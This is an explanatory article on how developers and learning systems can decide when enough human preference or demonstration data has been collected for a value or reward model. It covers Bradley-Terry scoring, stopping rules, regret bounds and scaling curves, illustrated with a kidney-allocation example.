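# Deciding When Enough Human Value Data Has Been Collected for an AI System

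## What would it mean to have enough data about human values?

A value model is a learned model that predicts or scores what people value. Developers train one when they want an AI system to serve aims that nobody can write down as a formula, such as picking the more helpful of two chatbot answers or deciding which patient should come first for a scarce organ. For language models, it is usually a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Value models learn from data on human behaviour, and gathering it takes money and people's time, so developers eventually have to stop collecting and start relying on the model.

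Counting examples is not enough to determine whether a dataset contains enough information about human values. A dataset can be large enough to determine every parameter in a value model, yet the model may still be wrong about the next case or omit something that everyone concerned cares about.

### From choices to scores

Value models learn mainly from two kinds of evidence. A demonstration is a recorded human action from which a learner infers the person's aims. If a driver takes a longer route to avoid a school at half past eight, the learner tries to infer what the driver is giving up time for and how much the driver values it. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper, describes it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A preference comparison is a human judgment that one of two options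 is better. Comparisons dominate in work on language models, largely because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the person sees both options in the set. In a demonstration, the set contains everything the person could have done, so the learner has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess makes its inferences worse. In both cases, they assume that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward, so people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best.

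With two options, this assumption gives the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and remains the standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.95. The predictions depend only on differences, so adding ten to every score does not change them.

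For a concrete case, take two patients who need the same kidney. Suppose that people's judgments follow a simple rule:

score = 0.2 × years of life gained + 0.5 × number of dependents

Patient A would gain 15 years and has no dependents, for a score of 3.0. Patient B would gain 5 years and has two dependents, for a score of 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. The difference is 1.0, so a judge prefers A with probability 0.73. Years gained and number of dependents are the model's features, the properties of an option that can affect its score.

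The learner has to infer the weights from the choices, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 judges in 100 choose A, the difference in scores must be about 1, so ten times the weight on years minus twice the weight on dependents equals 1. The true weights satisfy that equation, but so do 0.1 for years and 0 for dependents, and more judgments on the same two patients cannot distinguish between them. Judgments on a different pair can, such as two patients who would gain equally many years, one with two dependents and one with none. If 73 in 100 choose the patient with dependents, the weight on dependents must be 0.5, and the first equation then gives a weight of 0.2 on years.

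Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot crossing a room. When a person compares two paths to the goal, only one of which crosses a rug, their answer gives information about their preferences regarding the rug but not the goal.

### Three senses of "enough"

The first sense is convergence, meaning that further data of the same kind no longer noticeably change the model. The estimated weight on dependents would typically be off by about 0.11 with 100 judgments on each of the two pairs above, and by about 0.01 with 10,000 on each, after which another thousand would make no visible difference. Someone who saw the two weights settle might reasonably conclude that they had enough data.

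But suppose that every patient in the survey stood to gain between 5 and 15 years, and that judges attach no value to years beyond the fifteenth. Two new patients then arrive. Patient C would gain 40 years and has no dependents, and patient D would gain 20 years and has two. The model gives C a score of 8.0 and D a score of 5.0, so it predicts that 95 judges in 100 will choose C. By the judges' actual values, C is worth 3.0 and D is worth 4.0, and only 27 in 100 choose C. Surveying judges about more patients who would gain 5 to 15 years would not change either weight.

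A converged model can fail just as badly when it meets new judges. People who weigh years at 0.1 and dependents at 1.0 would score A at 1.5 and B at 2.5, reversing the original verdict. The model lacks stable generalisation, which means predictions that stay accurate in new situations and for new people, and that do not depend on which sample supplied the training data. Proofs that a learner will recover the right scores seldom guarantee stable generalisation. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a learned reward function matches the true one, up to a constant, on the courses of action that people compared, but notes that the result does not extend to other courses of action.

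A model can converge on wrong predictions even for the cases in its training data. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, so if judges prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, the model requires that they prefer A to C with probability 0.88. People's preferences may not follow this rule. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) tested the effect of breaking it, using two sets of artificial comparisons among 16 items. One set followed the rule and the other broke it, but both had the same best-fitting scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to their target in both sets. However, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points where the data broke the rule, compared with 2.8 where they followed it. The size of that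 gap depends on how the experimenters built the data, so it is weak evidence about human judges. The mathematics does imply that some gap remains, because training finds the closest model of the assumed form, which may not be close enough.

Completeness, the third sense, means leaving out no consideration that matters to the people concerned. Suppose that judges also care how long a patient has waited, with each year adding 0.4 to the patient's score, but the survey never mentioned waiting time. The weights on years and dependents still converge, and predictions still hold for new patients described in the same way and for new judges who read the same descriptions. But in the real queue, A has waited one year and B six. With waiting time included, their scores are 3.4 and 4.4, and people who know how long each has waited choose A only 27 times in 100.

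The omission is harder to spot if the judges saw waiting times but the model had no feature for them. If each dependent happened to go with one extra year of waiting among the surveyed patients, the model would learn a weight of 0.9 for dependents, made up of 0.5 for the dependents themselves and 0.4 for the waiting. It would predict very well until it was used at a hospital where the two were unrelated. A missing value therefore shows up as a failure of generalisation only if the model is tested on cases where that value is not correlated with the features already in it.

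Designers leave things out, sometimes knowingly. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people which patient attributes ought to count. Dependents came up 18 times, but the researchers kept only the three categories that came up more often.

### Error, regret and belief

Developers usually test a value model on judgments that they kept out of training but drew from the same source. A team with 1,000 judgments might fit the weights on 800 and test the model on the other 200. The model's error on those 200 is the held-out error. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard measure, which is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score, with half a point for a tie. On patients A and B, even a model with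 exactly the right weights "misses" 27 times in 100, because judges choose B that often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for two further checks: whether the model is calibrated, meaning that predictions of 73% come true about 73% of the time, and how the system built on the model behaves.

Held-out judgments come from the same source as the training data, so they would not reveal the trouble with patient C or the missing waiting times. Both problems involve distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it meets in use. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on a general collection of chatbot answers, then tested them on paraphrases and translations of similar answers and, separately, on mathematics and computer code. One design computed its score from the language model's internal representation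 of an answer, and the other used the probability of the answer's exact words. The second design usually did worse on the paraphrases and translations but as well or better on mathematics and code. Passing a test under one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass under another.

Held-out error measures how far a model's predictions are off, while regret measures how much worse a system's behaviour is, by the true values, than the best behaviour available. If the hospital gives the kidney to A because its model ignores waiting time, it achieves a value of 3.4 when it could have achieved 4.4, so the regret is 1.0. Prediction error doesn't always cause regret. Suppose the true values follow the simple rule without waiting time, but a model puts the weight on years at 0.3 instead of 0.2. Its prediction that 88 judges in 100 will choose A is clearly off, but it still ranks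 A first, so the kidney goes to the right patient and the regret is zero.

Nobody can compute regret directly, because that requires the true values, which the learner is still estimating. But the learner can track its uncertainty with a posterior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible value models after seeing the data. Suppose it considers only two candidates and gives each a probability of 0.50 at the start. One has weights 0.2 and 0.5, under which a judge picks A with probability 0.73. The other has weights 0.1 and 1.0, under which that probability is 0.27. If a judge picks A, the first candidate's probability rises to 0.73. It rises to 0.88 after a second such choice and to 0.95 after a third. A model that includes waiting time is not among the candidates, so its probability starts at zero and no amount of data can raise it.

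A learner's posterior that has narrowed to one candidate shows only that this candidate is more probable than the others someone thought to include.

### Enough for what?

The accuracy a value model needs depends on how it will be used. Freedman and colleagues used their scores only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. A correct ranking was enough for this purpose, since replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed almost nothing in simulation. They declined to use the same scores to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another, because they hadn't asked anyone about such choices.

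Imitating an expert is also sometimes easier than learning what the expert values. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without recovering the expert's reward function. Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and therefore that those features cover everything the expert values.

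The job also determines how much error is tolerable and how sure one needs to be that the error stays within that limit. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use both in a rule for when to stop collecting data. Under this rule, a robot has enough demonstrations once the probability that its regret is at most ε reaches α. Whoever sets ε and α must judge the stakes. A robot that puts away dishes can have a larger ε and a smaller α than an algorithm that allocates organs.

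The number of judgments needed rises steeply as the preference to be detected gets weaker. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculates how many it takes to detect that people prefer one option at all. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching a real preference, the number is roughly 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the true preference probability from 0.5. For patients A and B, with a probability of 0.73, this is about 50 judgments. A probability of 0.56 takes about 731, and 0.51 takes more than 26,000. Lowering the permitted risk of a false alarm from 5% to 1% also raises the number, from 395 to 560 when δ is 0.082. These are best-case numbers because they assume that every judgment is independent of the others.

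In principle, a team should keep asking people for judgments as long as the expected fall in regret, added up over every decision the system will make, is worth more than the questions cost. Lambert puts a smaller commercial contract for preference data at about $500,000, and expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. But the team has to estimate the fall in regret from its current model. If the model leaves out waiting time, the expected benefit of asking about it comes out as zero, and the calculation will favour stopping however much waiting time matters to the patients in the queue.

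## Can a learning system calculate when to stop asking?

A learning system can calculate when to stop, but only after someone has chosen a stopping rule, the condition under which data collection ends. Researchers have proposed four main kinds. A no-change rule ends collection once several new data points in a row leave the model unchanged. A held-out rule ends it once the model reproduces a set of human answers it was not trained on. An information-gain rule ends it once the answer to the next question would be worth less than the resources needed to get it. A regret rule ends it once the system can show that it would lose little by acting on what it has already learned.

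The no-change and held-out rules require very few assumptions about how people choose, but information-gain and regret rules require a full statistical model of the person, and their guarantees are only as reliable as that model.

### Waiting for the model to settle

Trinh and colleagues compared their own method with the no-change rule, which they borrowed from ordinary supervised learning. Under this rule, a robot infers the most probable reward function after each demonstration and works out the best policy for it. A policy specifies which action to take in every situation. The robot stops when the policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row. They tried values of p from 1 to 5.

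This rule can fail because repetitive data also leave a policy unchanged. If someone teaches a robot to drive by repeatedly showing it an empty motorway, the later demonstrations don't change its policy, so with p = 3 the rule is soon met even though the robot has never seen a junction. Choosing demonstrations at random helps, but the robot can still easily miss junctions. If one demonstration in 20 includes a junction, the chance that the next three all lack one is 0.95³, or 86%. To get that chance below 5%, the robot would have to wait for 59 unchanged demonstrations in a row.

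The no-change rule can also stop data collection too late. In tasks with continuous positions and speeds, many reward functions explain the same demonstrations about equally well. The most probable one keeps changing as data arrive, so the policy does too, even when each version would perform well.

Under the held-out rule, the robot sets aside every i-th demonstration and stops when its policy picks the person's action in all of them. This tests what the robot would do, but with i = 5 the robot learns nothing from a fifth of the demonstrations, and a small test set is easy to pass by luck. After five demonstrations the set contains one case, which a policy that is wrong half the time would pass half the time. Even ten matches out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a policy that disagrees with the person a quarter of the time. The rule can also be too strict, since a robot that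 walks around the left side of a table fails if the person walked around the right, even when nobody cares which side it takes.

### Weighing the next question against its cost

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the information-gain rule. A robot shows a person two possible motions and asks which is better. For each possible question, it calculates the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the person's weights and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or stops if that value is negative.

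The expected reduction is a difference between two uncertainties, both measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights

The learner in the kidney example gives equal probability to two value models, one under which a judge picks patient A with probability 0.73 and one under which that probability is 0.27. Its uncertainty about the judge's choice is therefore 1 bit. Knowing the judge's weights would still leave 0.84 bits, because judges are not fully predictable, so the question is worth 0.16 bits. If the judges pick A three times in a row, the value of the next question falls to 0.13 bits after the first answer, 0.07 after the second and 0.03 after the third. If the cost of asking is equivalent to 0.035 bits, the learner stops after the third answer,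 when the first model has a probability of 0.95.

The learner can stop only because information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty, which gives a question with two identical options a score of zero. An older method, volume removal, picks the question whose answers should eliminate the most candidates on average. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this method gives a question with identical options the highest possible score, so a learner that waited for the scores to fall would never stop. Volume removal also overrates less extreme questions that hardly anyone could answer reliably, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

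Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that the learner should stop if and only if the best available question has negative net value. The proof relies on the fact that an answer is worth less, on average, to a learner that already has other answers. If no single question is worth its cost now, no fixed list of further questions is worth its total cost.

The proof has a gap, though, because a learner doesn't have to commit to a fixed list. Suppose the learner above has heard A three times and asks once more anyway, at a net loss of 0.005 bits. With probability 0.71 the judge picks A again and the learner stops. With probability 0.29 the judge picks B, which puts the learner back where it was after two answers. One more question is then worth 0.07 bits, for a net gain of about 0.035 bits. Averaged over both cases, this plan beats stopping immediately by about 0.005 bits. The loss from following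 the rule is tiny here, but the rule isn't optimal in the sense claimed, because it ignores the chance that a surprising answer will make another question worth asking.

The same group ran into this difficulty elsewhere. In 2019 they claimed that choosing the best question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) kept the stopping theorem but withdrew this claim, because the result behind it requires that answers never become more valuable after a surprise.

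A more practical problem is that the rule requires someone to state in bits how much a person's time is worth, and it is unclear how to do that for a minute of a transplant surgeon's time. In the 2019 tests, the researchers chose this figure by simulation. They ran 100 simulated users whose true weights they knew, found for each one the figure at which the learner would have stopped just as its estimate settled, and used the average on 100 new simulated users. They counted an estimate as settled when its closeness to the true weights had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions. The figure therefore came from a no-change rule applied to closeness to the true weights, which nobody can observe in a real person.

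With that penalty on questions, the learner stopped near the peak of information gained minus total penalty in all four simulated tasks. This is evidence that the rule serves its own objective, but only indirect evidence that the resulting robots would behave well. The researchers also ran studies with people, 15 on simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot arm, who found the information-gain questions easier. Each person answered a fixed set of 30 questions, so these studies did not test the stopping rule.

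Counting bits of information is also the wrong measure if the aim is good decisions, because an answer can be informative without changing what anyone should do. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that once it is clear that one action beats another in some situation, a robot that only needs to act well can stop asking about that situation, while one that has to learn the reward function has reason to keep asking.

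### Limiting what could go wrong

Regret rules ask how much the system could lose by stopping now. The strictest version uses minimax regret, which Boutilier and colleagues first applied to one-off decisions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to tasks that involve a sequence of actions. The learner starts with every reward function that is consistent with the person's answers so far. For each policy, it finds the reward function under which that policy would lose the most compared with the best alternative. It then picks the policy for which this worst loss is smallest:

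minimax regret = min over policies f of max over reward functions r of (best value under r − value of f under r)

For the two kidney patients, suppose the learner has established that a year of life counts for 0.2, but has only narrowed the value of a dependent to between 0.3 and 1.2. Patient A still scores 3.0, while patient B, who has two dependents, scores between 1.6 and 3.4. Giving the kidney to A could lose at most 0.4, and giving it to B could lose at most 1.4, so the learner would choose A, with a minimax regret of 0.4. If that regret is too high, the learner can ask whether a dependent counts for at least 0.75. If the answer is no, B scores at most 2.5, so A is certainly the better choice and the minimax regret is zero. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) points out that a minimax regret of zero guarantees that the recommended option is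 the person's favourite. The learner can therefore stop, even though a dependent might still count for anything between 0.3 and 0.75.

Regan and Boutilier found the same pattern on a larger scale. They generated 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each and asked simulated users whether a given reward exceeded some number. Minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, while the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width. A strategy that always halved the widest remaining range cut the total width to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. The system had found a nearly optimal policy within 50 questions and used the rest to prove that the policy was that good.

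Regan and Boutilier could calculate minimax regret exactly only for small tasks. One larger task, dividing computing resources between servers, had 900 combinations of situation and action. For this they used a faster approximation that can understate the regret, so a learner that relies on it might stop slightly early. A bigger limitation is that their method assumes every answer is correct. If a judge says "no" by mistake, the learner permanently discards the true weight and may then calculate a regret of zero.

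Allowing for mistakes creates the opposite problem. If people sometimes choose the worse option, no answer completely rules out any reward function, so the worst case stays bad however many answers the system collects. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by replacing the worst case with a high quantile of the posterior. They used value-at-risk, a measure from finance. The 95% value-at-risk of a robot's regret is the level that its regret stays below with probability 0.95. In their example, a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound on its regret is too high, it can request more demonstrations before it works with patients.

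### Demonstration sufficiency, step by step

Trinh and colleagues use this bound to check the condition in their stopping rule, which they call demonstration sufficiency. The robot repeats the following procedure after every demonstration.

It first updates its posterior over the weights on known features, using the usual exponential model of choice, in which a parameter β sets how reliable people are assumed to be. It samples from the posterior, which has no closed-form formula, using a Markov chain, a random walk through the possible weights that visits each region in proportion to its probability. It then adopts the best policy for the most probable reward function.

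Next, the robot calculates how badly this policy would do if each sampled reward function were the true one. Raw regret is hard to interpret, because multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the regret by ten without changing what anyone should do. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide it by the regret of acting at random:

normalised regret = (value of best policy − value of robot's policy) / (value of best policy − value of random actions)

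If the best policy is worth 10 under a sampled reward function, random actions 2 and the robot's policy 8, the normalised regret is (10 − 8)/(10 − 2), or 0.25. A regret of 0 means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random actions.

With 100 samples, the robot now has 100 values of normalised regret, which it sorts from smallest to largest. The obvious estimate of the 95% quantile is the 95th smallest value, but that estimate is too low more often than not. Each sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true quantile. The 95th smallest value exceeds the true quantile only if at most 94 of the 100 samples fall below it, and the binomial distribution gives this a probability of just 38%. The probability is 88% for the 98th smallest value and 96% for the 99th. Trinh and colleagues require at least 95%, so the bound is the 99th smallest value. (One sentence in their paper,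 taken literally, gives the 98th, but their binomial equation and the formula in their appendix both give the 99th.)

The robot stops if the bound is no higher than the threshold ε, and otherwise requests another demonstration. Suppose ε is 0.10, the 95th smallest value is 0.08 and the 99th is 0.14. The robot would stop if it used the 95th value, but the margin for sampling error makes it use the 99th, so it requests another demonstration. The margin also means the robot needs at least 59 samples, because with fewer, even the largest value falls short of the required 95% confidence. These figures assume the samples are independent, but successive steps of a random walk tend to be close together, so a robot may need more samples than the formula gives.

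This procedure does not depend on whether the policy has stopped changing. When demonstrations are redundant or ambiguous, many reward functions remain plausible. The robot's policy does badly under some of them, so the bound stays high. Trinh and colleagues checked this by giving robots either informative demonstrations or ones that would fit many goals. The robots requested more demonstrations when the demonstrations were more ambiguous.

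They also describe a variant for robots that already have a safe but mediocre policy. The robot stops asking once it is confident that its new policy beats the old one by a chosen percentage.

### How well the regret rule performed

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments. Two of them, a grid in which a robot walks to a goal and a simple road with traffic, have a finite number of situations. The other two, a spacecraft landing and a robot moving past a pit of lava, have continuous positions and speeds. Simulated experts gave optimal demonstrations from randomly chosen starting points. The tests used a 95% quantile and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

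The researchers scored each rule with F1, which combines two kinds of error: stopping when the true regret is still above the threshold, and continuing when it is already below. A score of 1 means no errors. In the two finite environments, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold and used at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The no-change rule needed a median of 12% fewer demonstrations than the regret rule, but had a much lower F1. In the continuous environments, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

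The regret rule's F1 score differed statistically significantly from the no-change rule's, but not from the held-out rule's. The regret rule therefore seems to have matched the held-out rule's accuracy with less data. F1 also treats stopping too early and stopping too late as equally bad. A rule that stopped correctly 90 times and too early 10 times would score 0.95, even though that many early stops could be unacceptable for a robot that lifts patients.

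Older guarantees require far more demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's method, and a later one by Syed and Schapire, use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average can stray from the true average, whatever the distribution. Trinh and colleagues calculated that, on a common set of grid tasks, guaranteeing a normalised regret of 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 1,624,056 demonstrations with Abbeel and Ng's bound and 3,654,126 with Syed and Schapire's. Doubling the permitted regret cuts these numbers to a quarter, but even at 0.5, Abbeel and Ng's bound would need 64,963. In a similar grid with 25 squares, the Bayesian bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

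Much of that saving comes from the Bayesian bound's assumptions. The Hoeffding bounds have to hold for any weights the expert might have, including ones that the expert's behaviour makes very unlikely. The Bayesian bound discounts these, but it relies on a model of human choice to identify them.

The researchers then recruited 11 people from a university campus to teach simulated robots on the grid and the road, without telling them which stopping rule was in use. Afterwards, each participant rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's policy matched what they intended.

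| | Regret rule | No-change rule | Held-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Road: share of situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Road: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not (p was between 0.05 and 0.1 in both environments). With 11 participants, only a large difference would have shown up reliably, so it remains unclear whether people were happier with the results. The human teachers needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated experts to get the robot to its threshold, even though 14% of their demonstrations on the grid and 8% on the road were suboptimal. They probably needed fewer because people choose instructive examples.

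The participants were also acting out values that the robot could represent. On the grid, the researchers gave them a weight for each colour of square. On the road, they chose their own weights, but only for features the researchers had listed, such as lanes, collisions and a patch of dirt. The study therefore tested whether the rule copes with real human mistakes, but could not test it on real human values.

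### What the guarantee depends on

The 95% in the rule is the learner's own probability. It depends on a prior, a list of features and a model of human error, and it can be badly wrong if any of these is wrong. A learner with no feature for waiting time, for example, can report a bound of zero while patients who have waited for years keep losing out.

A mistaken β can have a similar effect. After two choices of A in the kidney example, a learner that assumes score differences sway judges twice as strongly as they do would give the first model a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.88. Trinh and colleagues found that their rule tolerates a fair amount of the kind of error they simulated, with wrongful stops staying below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal and overall accuracy staying above 95% until about 30% were. On a simulated robot-arm task in Bıyık and colleagues'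 2020 paper, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, though still better than starting with none. They attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, which had concentrated the posterior in the wrong place. Because a regret rule stops when the posterior is concentrated, putting too much trust in poor demonstrations could make it stop too early.

These methods also assume that each answer is independent of the others once the person's weights are fixed. If a judge repeats a verdict out of habit or copies a colleague, the learner still counts each verdict as separate evidence. This partly undoes the regret rule's advantage on redundant data. Repeating a motorway demonstration can make the robot overconfident about motorways, even though it won't teach the robot about junctions.

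Even when every assumption holds, the bound does not limit how badly the robot could perform in the remaining 5% of the posterior. Two robots can have the same 95% value-at-risk even if, in those cases, one would be slightly clumsy and the other would drop the patient. Raising the quantile to 99% helps, but the robot then needs at least 299 samples for the same margin of safety.

Sampling limits how large a task the robot can handle. For each sampled reward function, the robot has to solve the whole planning problem again to find the best policy. With 100 samples and 20 demonstrations, that comes to 2,000 planning problems, in addition to those it solves while running the Markov chain. This is trivial on a small grid, but Trinh and colleagues name the repeated sampling as a limitation even for their own simulations.

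More recent theory has improved the choice of questions within the same limits. Bajgar and colleagues aim for the same target and prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to reach it with imperfect experts. They also show that a bad choice of questions can prevent a learner from ever reaching its stopping condition. One earlier method requests demonstrations that start where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. If the environment contains a "jail" square that no action leads out of, every action there is equally good, so the expert acts at random and the method can keep requesting demonstrations from the jail without learning anything. The new method avoids this problem, but it assumes a finite task and a known β, and in practice it stops after a fixed number of demonstrations.

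### Language models

Little work seems to apply these rules to language models. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns which pairs of answers people should compare, and much less of it addresses when they can stop. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) treats active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions, as a way to make preference collection more efficient. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that looks for new comparisons similar to those the current reward model gets wrong or judges with low confidence. In a second stage, reward models select the comparisons instead, and the dataset grows without further human supervision. Moving to that stage is a decision to stop asking people, but a good method for choosing comparisons doesn't by itself determine when to move.

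*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs of answers that the reward model scores almost equally, and reports that this produces more accurate reward models. Bıyık and colleagues wanted to avoid asking people about close calls, but the two approaches are compatible because pairs can be close for different reasons. A learner gains nothing from a comparison of two nearly identical answers. However, two patients can also tie because their strengths balance, as when one would gain 15 years and the other would gain 5 and has four dependents. Judgments on that pair show how people weigh years against dependents, which is what the learner needs to know.

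The regret rule is the most attractive one to transfer but also the hardest. A chatbot's reward model can have billions of parameters, and nobody can draw a trustworthy sample from the posterior over them. Even with a sample of 100 reward models, calculating the full regret would mean training a separate language model against each one to find out how good the best behaviour is, and repeating this after every batch of comparisons. A team could instead calculate a narrower regret, such as the regret from choosing among 16 answers the chatbot has already written. This would only require scoring those answers under each sampled reward model, but the sample would still have to include the ways the reward model might be wrong.

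A bound that holds for one version of a chatbot also doesn't carry over to the next. Lambert explains that developers need comparisons between answers from the model they are training. Training on those comparisons then changes the model's answers.

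## Does more preference data keep improving a value model?

A team that cannot calculate its reward model's regret can still check whether new comparisons are helping. It trains the model on growing amounts of data, tests each version on the same judgments and plots the results as a learning curve. A flat curve can mean that buying more comparisons would waste money, but the curve can also flatten while the model still has a lot to learn.

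### Reading the curve

The vertical axis often shows the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A reward model's loss on one comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. The curve shows the average loss over all test comparisons. Guessing, which assigns each option a probability of 0.5, gives a loss of 0.69. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.58 on patients A and B, because judges choose A 73% of the time and B 27%. A curve for this comparison that levels off at 0.60 therefore shows most of the possible improvement over guessing, but readers can only recognise this if they already know the 73% figure.

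Progress also slows long before it stops. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judges. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on its choices, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and scored the picks with the large model. The picks' improvement over an average answer grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, adding 10,000 comparisons to 600 brings over a hundred times as much improvement as adding 10,000 to 300,000. A team with 300,000 would see a curve that looks flat, but if the pattern held, going from 300,000 to 3 million would still add roughly 90% as much improvement as going from 30,000 to 300,000 did.

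They explain this shape by comparing the task to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. Their proof assumes that the quality of one answer is unrelated to the quality of another. Reward models don't learn that way, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. But in the experiments, a curve in log M fitted the smallest model's results almost as well. The labels also came from a single model, so the experiments don't capture disagreement between people. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used a similar model in place of human judges and varied the size of the dataset, but they found no simple rule for how size affected the results.

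A flat curve has at least five possible causes, and each would look the same on the plot.

| Cause | Example from the kidney survey | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the pattern | The weights have settled at their true values | Better labels, larger models and new kinds of cases all fail to help |
| The labels are noisy | Tired judges click at random | Careful judges' answers to the same questions improve the model |
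| The model is too simple | Years beyond the fifteenth add no value, but the model can only add the same amount for every year | A more flexible model does better on the same data |
| The new data repeat the old | Every new judgment is about patients A and B | Judgments on other patients change the weights |
| The test measures the wrong thing | No test question mentions waiting time | A different test gives a different curve |

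All of these checks involve changing something other than the amount of data.

Random labeling mistakes usually slow improvement without stopping it. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the improvement still followed roughly the same curve. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the model learns them as if they were preferences. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked popular preference datasets against an independent reward model, whose scores often conflicted with the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4 had supplied for one of them, though the comparison doesn't show which was wrong.

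Repetition can be hard to spot in a large dataset. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a result that learning from limited data depends partly on connectivity, meaning how well the comparisons link the options. If every comparison is between two children or two adults, even a million judgments will not show how people choose between a child and an adult.

### Fifteen million forum comparisons

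Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, measured performance over a much larger range of data. They collected about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each comparison paired two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net upvotes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources, which they divided into three groups.

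On adversarial tests, where one answer looks good but contains an error or misses the point, the loss fell steadily at every model size. It followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by the same proportion.

On objective tests, such as mathematics and code with checkable answers, whether more data helped depended on the size of the model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalise on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. A team with only the smallest model would have seen flat curves and might have blamed the data instead of the model.

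On subjective tests, more data did not help at any size. These tests used choices made by trained annotators, GPT-4, and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Losses soon levelled off, and some rose.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. The longer answer won in most of the training pairs, and the models learned to favour length first. Early in training, a model was right 82% of the time when the longer answer had won and only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose, so the model came to rely less on length. If the people or systems behind a test favour long, heavily formatted answers, a model that has stopped favouring them will score worse even if it has become a better judge of content.

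They tested this explanation by adding length and formatting as separate predictors alongside each model's score, so that every model got full credit for style. The adjustment mattered more as training went on, as the explanation predicts. With it, the 72-billion-parameter model came out ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's choices. But more training data still brought no improvement, which they call an open question. The adjustment made little difference on the trained annotators' test, where the curve was already flat. Style therefore helps explain why larger models looked no better on these tests, but not why more data failed to help.

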